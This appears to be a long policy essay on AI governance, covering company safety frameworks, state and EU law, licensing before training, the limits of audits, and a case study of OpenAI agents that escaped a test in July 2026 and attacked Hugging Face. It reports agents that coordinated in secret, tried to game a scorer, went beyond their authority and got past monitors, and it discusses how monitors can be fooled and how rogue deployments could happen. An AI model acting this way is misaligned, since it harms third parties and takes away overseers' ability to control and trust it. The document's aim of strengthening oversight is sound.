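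Anthropic's answer is right about misalignment. Keeping a model internal protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it does nothing to stop an agent from influencing its successor, and it means that fewer outsiders can find the model's faults. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety measures could keep up. If a company pauses releases while its internal models continue to improve, the public sees less and less of what the company has.

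### What companies have promised

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's original framework set levels of ability and the protections each would require. The company committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the protections for it were ready.

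Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic argued that the overall risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that a company has an incentive not to admit crossing a threshold that triggers a costly pause.

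Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has close rivals whose safety is doubtful, which seems the most likely situation, nothing obliges it to wait. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company can.

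In return, Anthropic promised to disclose more. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must cover internal models that do large-scale, fully autonomous research. Williams and Freund came to accept the change, partly because the old policy had an escape clause and they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still object that the company will largely be "grading its own homework". According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many other outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's safety promises could be relied on.

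The new policy includes a threshold that applies when AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a document dated 9 November concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model had not met it. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to measures such as ambitious security research and logging all critical AI development work, but not to a pause.

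Anthropic chose to slow down slightly. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under one of them, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the delay could grow over time.

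If a successor takes three to six months to train, a 14-day wait adds about 8 to 15 per cent to the time each generation takes, and less if older models continue the research in the meantime. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver should stop. The wait does very little to slow AI down, but it is more useful as a precedent because it restricts internal use directly and gives testers two weeks before the model can influence its successor.

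### What is voluntary and what a government can enforce

California's SB 53 turns part of this voluntary system into law. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. These planning and reporting duties cover internal deployment, but the law gives no official the power to refuse it.

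The law's strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Developers therefore have some incentive to promise the state less than they promise the public. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so abandoning a promise in its scaling policy would not necessarily break the law.

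The EU's AI Act has stronger penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test and secure them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model. But for the most part, these duties apply only if the developer places the model on the European market. The Act's preamble exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Act may therefore not cover a model that an American laboratory uses only internally.

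American federal policy relies mainly on cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 set up a pre-release review that PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes as voluntary. Under the order, the government asks for a month of early access, down from 90 days in a previous draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

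In September, the chief executives of five technology companies and the president of OpenAI signed a White House accord. It recommends internal controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes part of the deal as "police yourselves". In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but sets no common limit on risk.

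| Measure | Decisions it affects | If a company ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Training, internal use, release | Bad publicity, and the company can rewrite the framework |
| White House accord, Paris Call | Mostly testing and internal controls | No legal penalty |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Release | No penalty for declining the review |
| California's SB 53 | Release, with reports on internal use | Fine of up to $1 million per violation |
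| EU AI Act | Release in Europe, with some earlier notice | Large fines, and an order to withdraw the model |
| American export controls | Access to a model, including one already released | Legal penalties |

Enforceable measures can stop a model only at release or later. Before release, a developer's obligations are mostly to keep its own promises and file reports.

### Proposals to slow or stop development

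Several groups want to fill that gap. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed safely and keep control, and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* that they included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. In a poll published with the statement, 64 per cent of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable.

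The prohibition would apply to the right decision, but the statement does not specify how an authority would recognise a superintelligence before anyone had built it. A workable law would need a substitute that officials can measure in advance, such as computing power.

The developers' own employees asked for less in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). The signatories asked the American government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

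Within about a day, 1,224 people had signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the statement. According to a tally in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories made up about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's AI staff. This is good evidence that senior people at rival companies expect to need a way to slow down, but weaker evidence that they would use it, since signing required nothing of their employers. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement played down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

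By September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must not only prepare but also improve capabilities more slowly, so that risk prevention can keep up. His November essay outlines a law with risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside each company, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. MIRI disputes that last belief, so the two sides could agree on these measures and still disagree about when to use them.

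### Would competition defeat a gate?

Developers usually cite competition as their reason for not stopping alone. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both wait for a safety check and 1 if both continue. If only one continues, it gains 5 and the other gets 0. Each gains more by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and end up with 1 each. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the same dilemma and reports that about 40 per cent of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

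A law can change this by penalising whoever continues. In the example, any penalty above 2 makes waiting the better choice for both. The payoffs also depend on what the developers believe. If they thought racing ahead alone was dangerous enough to reduce its value from 5 to 2, each would prefer to wait as long as the other did. A way to verify that the other was waiting would then matter more than a penalty.

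Anthropic's conditional promises suit that second situation, but they are fragile because lacking strong evidence about even one competitor is enough to release Anthropic from them. If there are five competitors and Anthropic has an independent 90 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it will have strong evidence about all five only 59 per cent of the time.

In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that if one developer's model failed a test, the others would also pause related work until they had suitable precautions in place. In a September 2026 letter, legislators behind the state AI laws asked developers for a similar arrangement, a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, so a legal duty would be safer for them, and it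 would also be harder to abandon.

Competition between countries is a better objection, because no legislature can bind a foreign laboratory. But a country whose developers lead by six months can use some of that time for checks and remain ahead. It may lose less of its lead than it expects, since followers often learn from the leader's products and may slow down too. Once the lead is gone, a national gate has to become part of an international agreement. Otherwise, it will mostly affect which country takes the risk. Amodei proposes coordination with China alongside export controls, while MIRI wants a treaty. Even supporters of a treaty that halts development accept that the world would miss out on some benefits and the United States would lose its lead.

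### Verification, open models and the gatekeeper's power

An agreement does little good if a company can train in secret. Frontier training needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it harder to hide. Inspectors can look for large data centres, and governments can track who buys the chips. It is harder to tell whether chips in a known data centre are training a new model or serving customers. Evaluators with employee-like access could check the records to find out, and Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators. These checks would work better against a dishonest manager than against an AI agent that can alter the records. Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed, so inspectors would have to keep lowering the computing threshold for inspection and watch more companies.

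Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify them, and no authority can withdraw them. A company can also download a foreign model that never passed through the gate. In July 2026, Nvidia and other large technology companies urged American policymakers not to ban open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

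A check before training would treat open and closed developers alike, without banning open publication in general. A stricter check could apply before anyone publishes the weights of a very capable model, because publication can't be undone. These checks would not stop a foreign developer, but if open models trail the frontier by some months, the checks give a country that time to secure its infrastructure. This helps against misuse, and may also help against a misaligned agent if the agent is no more capable than the defences were designed to handle.

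The last objection is that requiring approval to train, use or release a model gives too much power to whoever grants it. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that licences would leave a few companies in control of the market, and events in 2026 partly supported this worry. Nolan describes two months in which the Trump administration restricted frontier models and released them selectively, with few rules and little transparency. An official with that much discretion could reward political allies or keep the strongest model for the government.

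Company executives already decide which models are trained, used internally or released. If frontier models stay inside the companies, a few directors will have abilities that no voter, customer or rival can use. A legislature that gives these decisions to an authority can at least require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal to a court. It can also separate the power to refuse a model from the power to use one, so that the authority gains nothing by keeping the model for itself. These limits would make the authority slower and more open to lobbying. An authority with these limits is still preferable to one person who is accountable to nobody, particularly since a misaligned agent would need to win over only that person.

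### Moving the licence before training

A licence before release and a licence before training ask for different judgements.

| | Before release | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority can examine | The finished model and its record inside the company | The plan, the security, the developer's history and the previous model |
| What it can reasonably decide | Whether this model is fit for these uses | Whether the developer can run this training safely and stop it |
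| What may already have happened | Months of internal use | Internal use of earlier models only |
| Main cost of a mistaken refusal | The public loses a product that exists | Nobody finds out what the model could have done |

A licence issued before training cannot certify a model that doesn't exist yet, so it works best as a conditional permit, followed by later checks. Suppose a planned training run would produce a dangerous agent, and an authority has a 30 per cent chance of recognising the danger and blocking the agent before training, 50 per cent before internal use and 50 per cent before release. If only release requires a licence, the agent is always used internally and reaches the public half the time. With all three checks, it is used internally 35 per cent of the time and reaches the public 17.5 per cent of the time.

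Those detection rates are invented, and they assume that each check's mistakes are independent of the others'. An agent that fools the testers before internal use would probably fool them again before release, in which case the last check adds little. But even a perfect check at release cannot reduce the first figure below 100 per cent.

The running example would therefore need five changes:

1. The developer registers any training run above a computing threshold and waits for a permit. The authority can refuse.
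2. The permit names points during the run at which auditors test the model, and the authority can halt the run at any of them.
3. The developer needs separate permission before the model works on the company's own systems. The strictest conditions apply to reviewing other models, changing monitoring software and helping to train a successor.
4. The release licence remains, with a stricter standard for publishing weights.
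5. The developer must show that it can withdraw the model. The same rules cover government laboratories and models built for the armed forces.

The third change would slow developers the most. They now use their models for most of their programming, so an inspector who delayed internal use would delay nearly everything else. A legislature could reduce the delay by allowing low-risk internal work in an isolated environment while auditors finish their tests. Developers should have to wait before using the model for research that improves AI itself, because a mistake there could pass into every later model. Anthropic has accepted a wait of 14 days for that kind of work, but a serious audit might take three months.

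## What must technical assurance supply before oversight can work?

The checks added to the licensing law would require an authority to make several decisions about each model using only what it can find out. If nobody can tell a misaligned model from a safe one, extra checks mostly add decisions that officials must guess at and may get wrong.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) catalogues the technical work that governments need before they can enforce rules on AI. Officials often lack the information to know where to intervene and the tools to carry out their decisions. Reuel and colleagues see this technical work as a complement to sociotechnical approaches such as Lazar and Nelson's, and warn against expecting technical fixes to settle social questions.

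### What each safeguard needs to know

Licensing requires tests that predict how a model will behave after the authority approves it. The authority must also know that customers are using the model the auditor tested, which is difficult because developers update their products constantly. Reuel and colleagues describe one possible method, in which the developer runs the audited system on secure hardware that issues a certificate. Every later answer comes with a certificate that a user can compare with the original, and the two won't match if the developer has changed anything. The method takes a lot of extra computing, and a developer may change the system more often than anyone can audit it.

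Assigning liability requires establishing what caused the harm and who was responsible. Suppose a purchasing agent pays a fraudulent invoice after negotiating with another firm's agent. One company trained the model, another built the product, and a third gave it access to a bank account. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts may struggle to trace such harm to a particular design choice, especially when developers keep their risk management private. If several agents interacted, working out how much each contributed is an open problem. A developer that expects courts to be unable to trace the harm has less reason to be careful.

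Incident-reporting rules work only if companies can detect incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the July 2026 incident. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It found them in public documents, private reports from companies and its own tests, so the count excludes any incidents that agents kept hidden.

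A treaty needs a way for each country to verify what the others are doing with their chips. This is probably the easiest of these needs to meet, because a chip's location is a physical fact. The licence may be the hardest case, because it requires predicting how a model would behave in circumstances that nobody can safely arrange, such as a real opportunity to take control of its developer.

### What capability tests can establish

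In a capability test, evaluators give a model a task and see whether it succeeds. Success proves that the model can do the task, but failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test didn't bring it out. Reuel and colleagues therefore say that behavioural tests give only a lower bound on a model's potential for harm.

Evaluators cannot test a language model on every possible input. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of just 20 tokens, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles.

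Test scores are also a poor guide to behaviour in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable models. Models can also often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

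While models are plainly weak, failing a test is still some evidence that a model lacks the capability being tested. A model that fails at every stage of a cyberattack, despite skilled efforts to help it succeed, probably cannot carry one out.

### How much an auditor can see

An auditor can examine more than a model's answers if the developer allows it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access.

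| Access | What the auditor can examine | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to the auditor's questions | Examples of bad behaviour, with little sign of the cause |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different answers | A more efficient search for failures |
| White-box | The weights and all internal activity, with the ability to retrain the model | A much stronger search, and some evidence about how the model works |
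| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results and plans for use | The origins of a fault, and tests that fill gaps in the developer's own |

An auditor with only black-box access cannot guarantee anything about a model from a finite number of questions without making further assumptions. White-box access helps partly because developers often suppress a dangerous ability without removing it, and an auditor who can briefly retrain the model may reveal it.

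*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit. Such access yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works on any kind of model and carries less risk of leaks. The paper also claims that the results are certain to match how the system would behave in practice. That is reasonable for a loan-scoring program, which gives the same answer whoever is asking, but much less so for an agent that can tell an auditor from a customer and may behave differently with each.

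*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, with greater confidence requiring greater access. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and relies mainly on querying several versions of the model. A second-level audit takes months at least. Auditors get partial access to the model's internals, see how the company allocated its computing power, interview staff and can switch off the model's safeguards to see how it behaves without them. The three-month audit in the licensing law would therefore reach about the second level.

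### Reading a model's internals and its reasoning

Interpretability might let an auditor examine how a model reaches its answers. Casper and colleagues describe a chatbot that may tell conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. An auditor can collect examples of this by asking questions, but finding none proves little. An auditor with white-box access can check whether the model's internal activity differs with the politics the user has mentioned. If no program can recover the user's politics from that activity, the model can hardly be tailoring its answers to them.

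An authority would like equally direct evidence about a model's aims, but in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that nobody could reliably supply it. Interpretability methods depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. Methods for detecting deception from a model's internal activity are not yet robust.

Reading a model's chain of thought, the written working it produces before it answers, is currently an effective way for auditors to spot misleading behaviour, but the working does not always match what the model is doing. If developers train a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning, the model can learn to mislead whoever reads that reasoning. The value of this evidence therefore depends on how the developer trained the model, and outsiders know that only if the developer tells them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), METR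 gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions when it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, and the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

People cannot read all this reasoning, so they use other models to monitor it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes an experiment in which agents attempted a second task alongside the one METR had set. Another model reviewed their actions and flagged agents that seemed to be doing this. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent, and the only model as strong as a superhuman agent may be a copy of that agent.

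A developer can combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The developer might argue that a model cannot copy itself to another computer, that monitors would notice an attempt, and that staff could shut down any copy that escaped. Auditors can then challenge each claim separately. However, an argument based on what a model cannot do no longer holds when the next model can do it.

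### What METR found inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 shows how much outsiders can establish when they have good access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and shared private information about how they used those models. METR asked what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

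METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

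METR assessed agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

The evidence about motive came largely from what agents had actually done, and METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

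To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. The most capable models of the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that the monitors would be very hard for them to defeat.

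This is the best evidence so far that an outside body can put an upper limit on the risk from internal agents, and METR needed fewer caveats than in its earlier projects. But the reassuring part of the conclusion depends on the agents being bad at stealth and needing to reason in readable text. A superhuman agent would not be bad at stealth, and a new model design could remove the need for readable reasoning.

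The findings therefore applied to particular models for a limited time. METR favours repeating such assessments periodically over examining each model once at release, and it carried out a second round from August to October 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes, among other analyses, examining whether a developer's training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment.

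### What a pass is worth

Suppose 10 per cent of the models that reach an audit are dangerous, and the audit wrongly fails 5 per cent of the safe ones. Of 1,000 models, 900 are safe, and 855 of those pass. If the audit catches 80 of the 100 dangerous models, the other 20 pass. A model that passes has a 20 in 875 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.3 per cent. If dangerous models behave better when tested and the audit catches only 20 of them, 80 pass, and the chance rises to 80 in 935, or about 8.6 per cent.

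| Share of dangerous models that the audit catches | Chance that a model is dangerous if it passes | Chance that it is dangerous if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 0% | 10.5% | 0% |

At a catch rate of 5 per cent, the audit is worthless because dangerous models fail as often as safe ones. The rate could fall below that if dangerous models tried harder to pass than safe ones did, and a pass would then slightly raise the estimated risk. But a fail triples the estimated risk even at a catch rate of 20 per cent, so a mediocre audit can still justify a refusal.

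These figures are also for a single licence. If an authority licensed 30 models, each with a 2.3 per cent chance of being dangerous, there would be about an even chance that at least one was dangerous. If the chance for each model were 8.6 per cent, the authority would reach even odds after licensing eight.

The catch rate is hard to measure. Researchers can build models with a known fault and see how often auditors find it. If auditors found the fault in 16 of 20 models, the best estimate would be 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 56 to 94 per cent. The risk after a pass could then be from 0.7 to 4.9 per cent. Reuel and colleagues also doubt that this method would work for properties that only the most capable models have, and a superhuman agent's talent for deception would be one such property.

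A weak audit can be worse than none. Casper and colleagues warn that poor audits can increase trust on false grounds, and *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a similar "false sense of security" from some alignment work. Suppose a power grid operator would admit no AI models if there were no audits, but admits every model that passes the audit with the 20 per cent catch rate. Then 80 dangerous models in every 1,000 gain access to the grid because of the audit.

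### What mathematics rules out

Some researchers have looked for a guarantee of safety instead of better odds. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that any procedure for certifying the safety of all highly expressive AI systems must sometimes make mistakes, fail to settle some cases or take impractically long.

The proof shows that part of the problem is undecidable, so no procedure can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. It also shows that for a fixed, finite system, a procedure can find the answer in principle but would need an impractical amount of computing in the worst case.

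Großmann collects related results. Verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Verification is harder still for one theoretical version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Alfonseca and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for sufficiently expressive systems, no general monitoring procedure can decide while the system is running whether an action will cause harm.

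These are all worst-case results. They rule out a method that works for every system, but as Großmann accepts, they do not imply that every restricted system or property is hard to verify. The same limits apply to ordinary software, and engineers still prove useful facts about particular programs. Researchers have used formal verification to study the safety of neural networks that prevent collisions between unmanned aircraft. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that verification faces fundamental limits as systems become more capable, but acknowledges that verification has shown promise on specific, bounded problems.

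A licensing authority can also give up one of the three requirements, that of settling every case. It can refuse any model that nobody has certified, even though some of those models would have been safe. The theorem does not rule this out. But nobody can yet certify the general behaviour of a frontier model, so the authority would have to refuse all frontier models or ask for a proof of something narrower.

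Narrower claims are often more useful. An engineer can check a precise claim such as "no program on this machine can send data outside the building" without understanding the model, whereas "this model will never cause a catastrophe" is too vague to prove. The mathematics is therefore a much bigger problem for an authority that wants to certify an agent's character than for one that wants to limit what the agent can reach.

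### Verifying an agreement between countries

Countries that agreed to limit training would need to know where the specialised chips are and what they are doing. Reuel and colleagues describe a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of it. The method still needs hardware that can prove which chip is answering.

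Under one proposal for checking what the chips have been used for, a developer records how it trained a model and saves digital fingerprints of the weights along the way. Inspectors then use a neutral computing cluster, which both sides trust, to check that the recorded training would have produced those weights. Randomness in training complicates the comparison, and in 2024 nobody had made the method efficient enough for the largest models. It also covers only the training that a country declares, and recognising hidden training was another open problem.

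Better hardware checks would not fix a badly chosen limit. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model's results by giving it more computing power while it answers, which a limit on training does not cover. Governments could also misuse the monitoring to watch people who use chips legitimately. Reuel and colleagues suggest designs that let owners prove what they did with their chips without giving anyone remote control of them.

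### What assurance needs from institutions

Technical assurance also depends on oversight. When Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024, every publicly known outside audit of a leading private model had relied on black-box access. They expected this to continue unless the law required more access, because opening models and records to auditors exposes a developer to leaks, embarrassment and possibly lawsuits. Companies had also lobbied against deeper access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code.

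Other industries have found ways to protect secrets during inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. American financial auditors must follow common standards set by a public oversight board and avoid conflicts of interest. AI auditors could likewise work in a secure room at the developer's offices, without taking away a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues think a developer's own employees may be more likely than outside auditors to pass secrets to competitors, who regularly try to hire them.

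METR's access in 2026 was far deeper, but it rested on voluntary agreements that the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) helped negotiate with the companies. METR protects its independence by accepting no payment for its assessments, but companies provide the access and the use of their models. A company that disliked the findings could decline to take part next time.

Voluntary disclosure has the same weakness. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) praises Anthropic for revealing alarming information that it did not have to publish in August, but the praise presumes that the company did not silently leave out the worst. A legal duty to disclose, with serious penalties for omissions, would give readers a better reason to believe that the worst had been included.

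Somebody also has to act on the findings, because even a perfect audit can't reduce the risk if developers ignore it. METR could warn that rogue deployments would soon become harder to stop, but it could not force a company to change anything. In the calculation above, the better audit catches 80 of the 100 dangerous models. If developers release half of those 80 anyway, 60 dangerous models reach the public instead of 20.

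### How much the authority has to know

Institutions can be useful before the technical work is finished, because not every safeguard requires proof of a model's aims. An authority can enforce a limit on chips, or a ban on connecting models to a power grid, without knowing anything about those aims. To let a company use a model internally under close monitoring, the authority needs good evidence of what the model can do, which METR was able to supply for the models of early 2026. It needs to know an agent's aims only when it gives a very capable agent broad access.

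The case for sociotechnical measures therefore depends on technical evidence, but this dependence doesn't refute it. An authority can safely permit only what the evidence supports, and the permission should end when that evidence no longer holds. No method available in 2026 could justify broad access for a superhuman agent. The evidence could justify refusing access, and deciding not to train such an agent would require far less evidence.

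The licensing law should therefore guarantee auditors white-box and outside-the-box access. Each audit report should state what access the auditors had, because nobody can interpret a pass without knowing this. The law should also require developers, under penalty, to disclose whether they have trained a model in ways that affect how its reasoning looks. The authority should regularly give auditors models with planted faults and publish how many the auditors find.

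The law lets the developer hire its auditor from an official list, so auditors who want more work have a reason to be lenient. The authority should assign the auditor instead and pay for the audit with a levy on all developers.

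## Testing the safeguards on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. The agents were well short of superhuman, so this should have been a fairly easy test for their safeguards. The case is unusually well documented because both companies published accounts and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' reasoning.

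*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. It reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

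In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must use one particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, and most joined the attack hoping to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so they could have submitted the answers.

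### Four chances to stop

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | How the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a file | None caught it |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Staff noticed, but escalation failed |
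| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to an evaluation | Monitoring worked, but staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident and begins repairs | Response dealt with the damage, but missed the cooperation between agents |
| 7 July | Evaluations resume | The decision to restart provided no effective check |
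| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board | Monitoring of agents' reasoning existed, but did not cover these evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects them and shuts them out | Downstream defence worked, but only after agents had taken data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Disclosure worked |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | Monitoring worked, eight days after the break-in began |
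| 21 July | OpenAI admits responsibility | Voluntary disclosure worked |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish reports | Investigation was voluntary and narrow |

OpenAI's decisive alert came 68 days after the first note, and 90 days after 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to the service. OpenAI's staff or tools had already noticed something wrong in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July.

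The June alert, two weeks before the break-in, was probably the best opportunity to intervene. The responders correctly worked out that agents in an ExploitGym evaluation were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Eight days later, the leaders handling the July security incident either did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance, although two groups of colleagues had already seen it.

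OpenAI had four chances to stop the agents: the May observation, the June alert, the July incident and the decision to restart. These were not independent safeguards, because each depended on somebody with authority recognising that agents in separate tests were cooperating. OpenAI admits that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer looking for an intruder and a researcher looking for cheating could each see part of the problem and assume it was someone else's responsibility.

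In the repairs of 5 and 6 July, responders closed the route the agents had used and restarted the evaluations. That would have been sensible for an ordinary fault, but the agents were opponents that could look for another way out, and they found another route to the internet within about a day of the restart.

### How Hugging Face found the attack

Hugging Face, the company under attack, did better than OpenAI, which was running the agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company spotted the intrusion by using language models to sort through security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. It also reported the attack to law enforcement and told the public within three days of shutting the agents out.

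Another safeguard hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an openly released Chinese model, and ran it on their own computers. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders (OpenAI, 2026). A government that relies on safety filters to stop hackers should also arrange access for trusted defenders before an emergency.

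Hugging Face's success was only partial. By the time it cut the agents off, they had run code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It may also have been lucky, because early on 12 July a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators do not know why, but think something outside the agents shut them down. It is therefore unclear how far the attack would have gone if Hugging Face had faced the whole group for another day.

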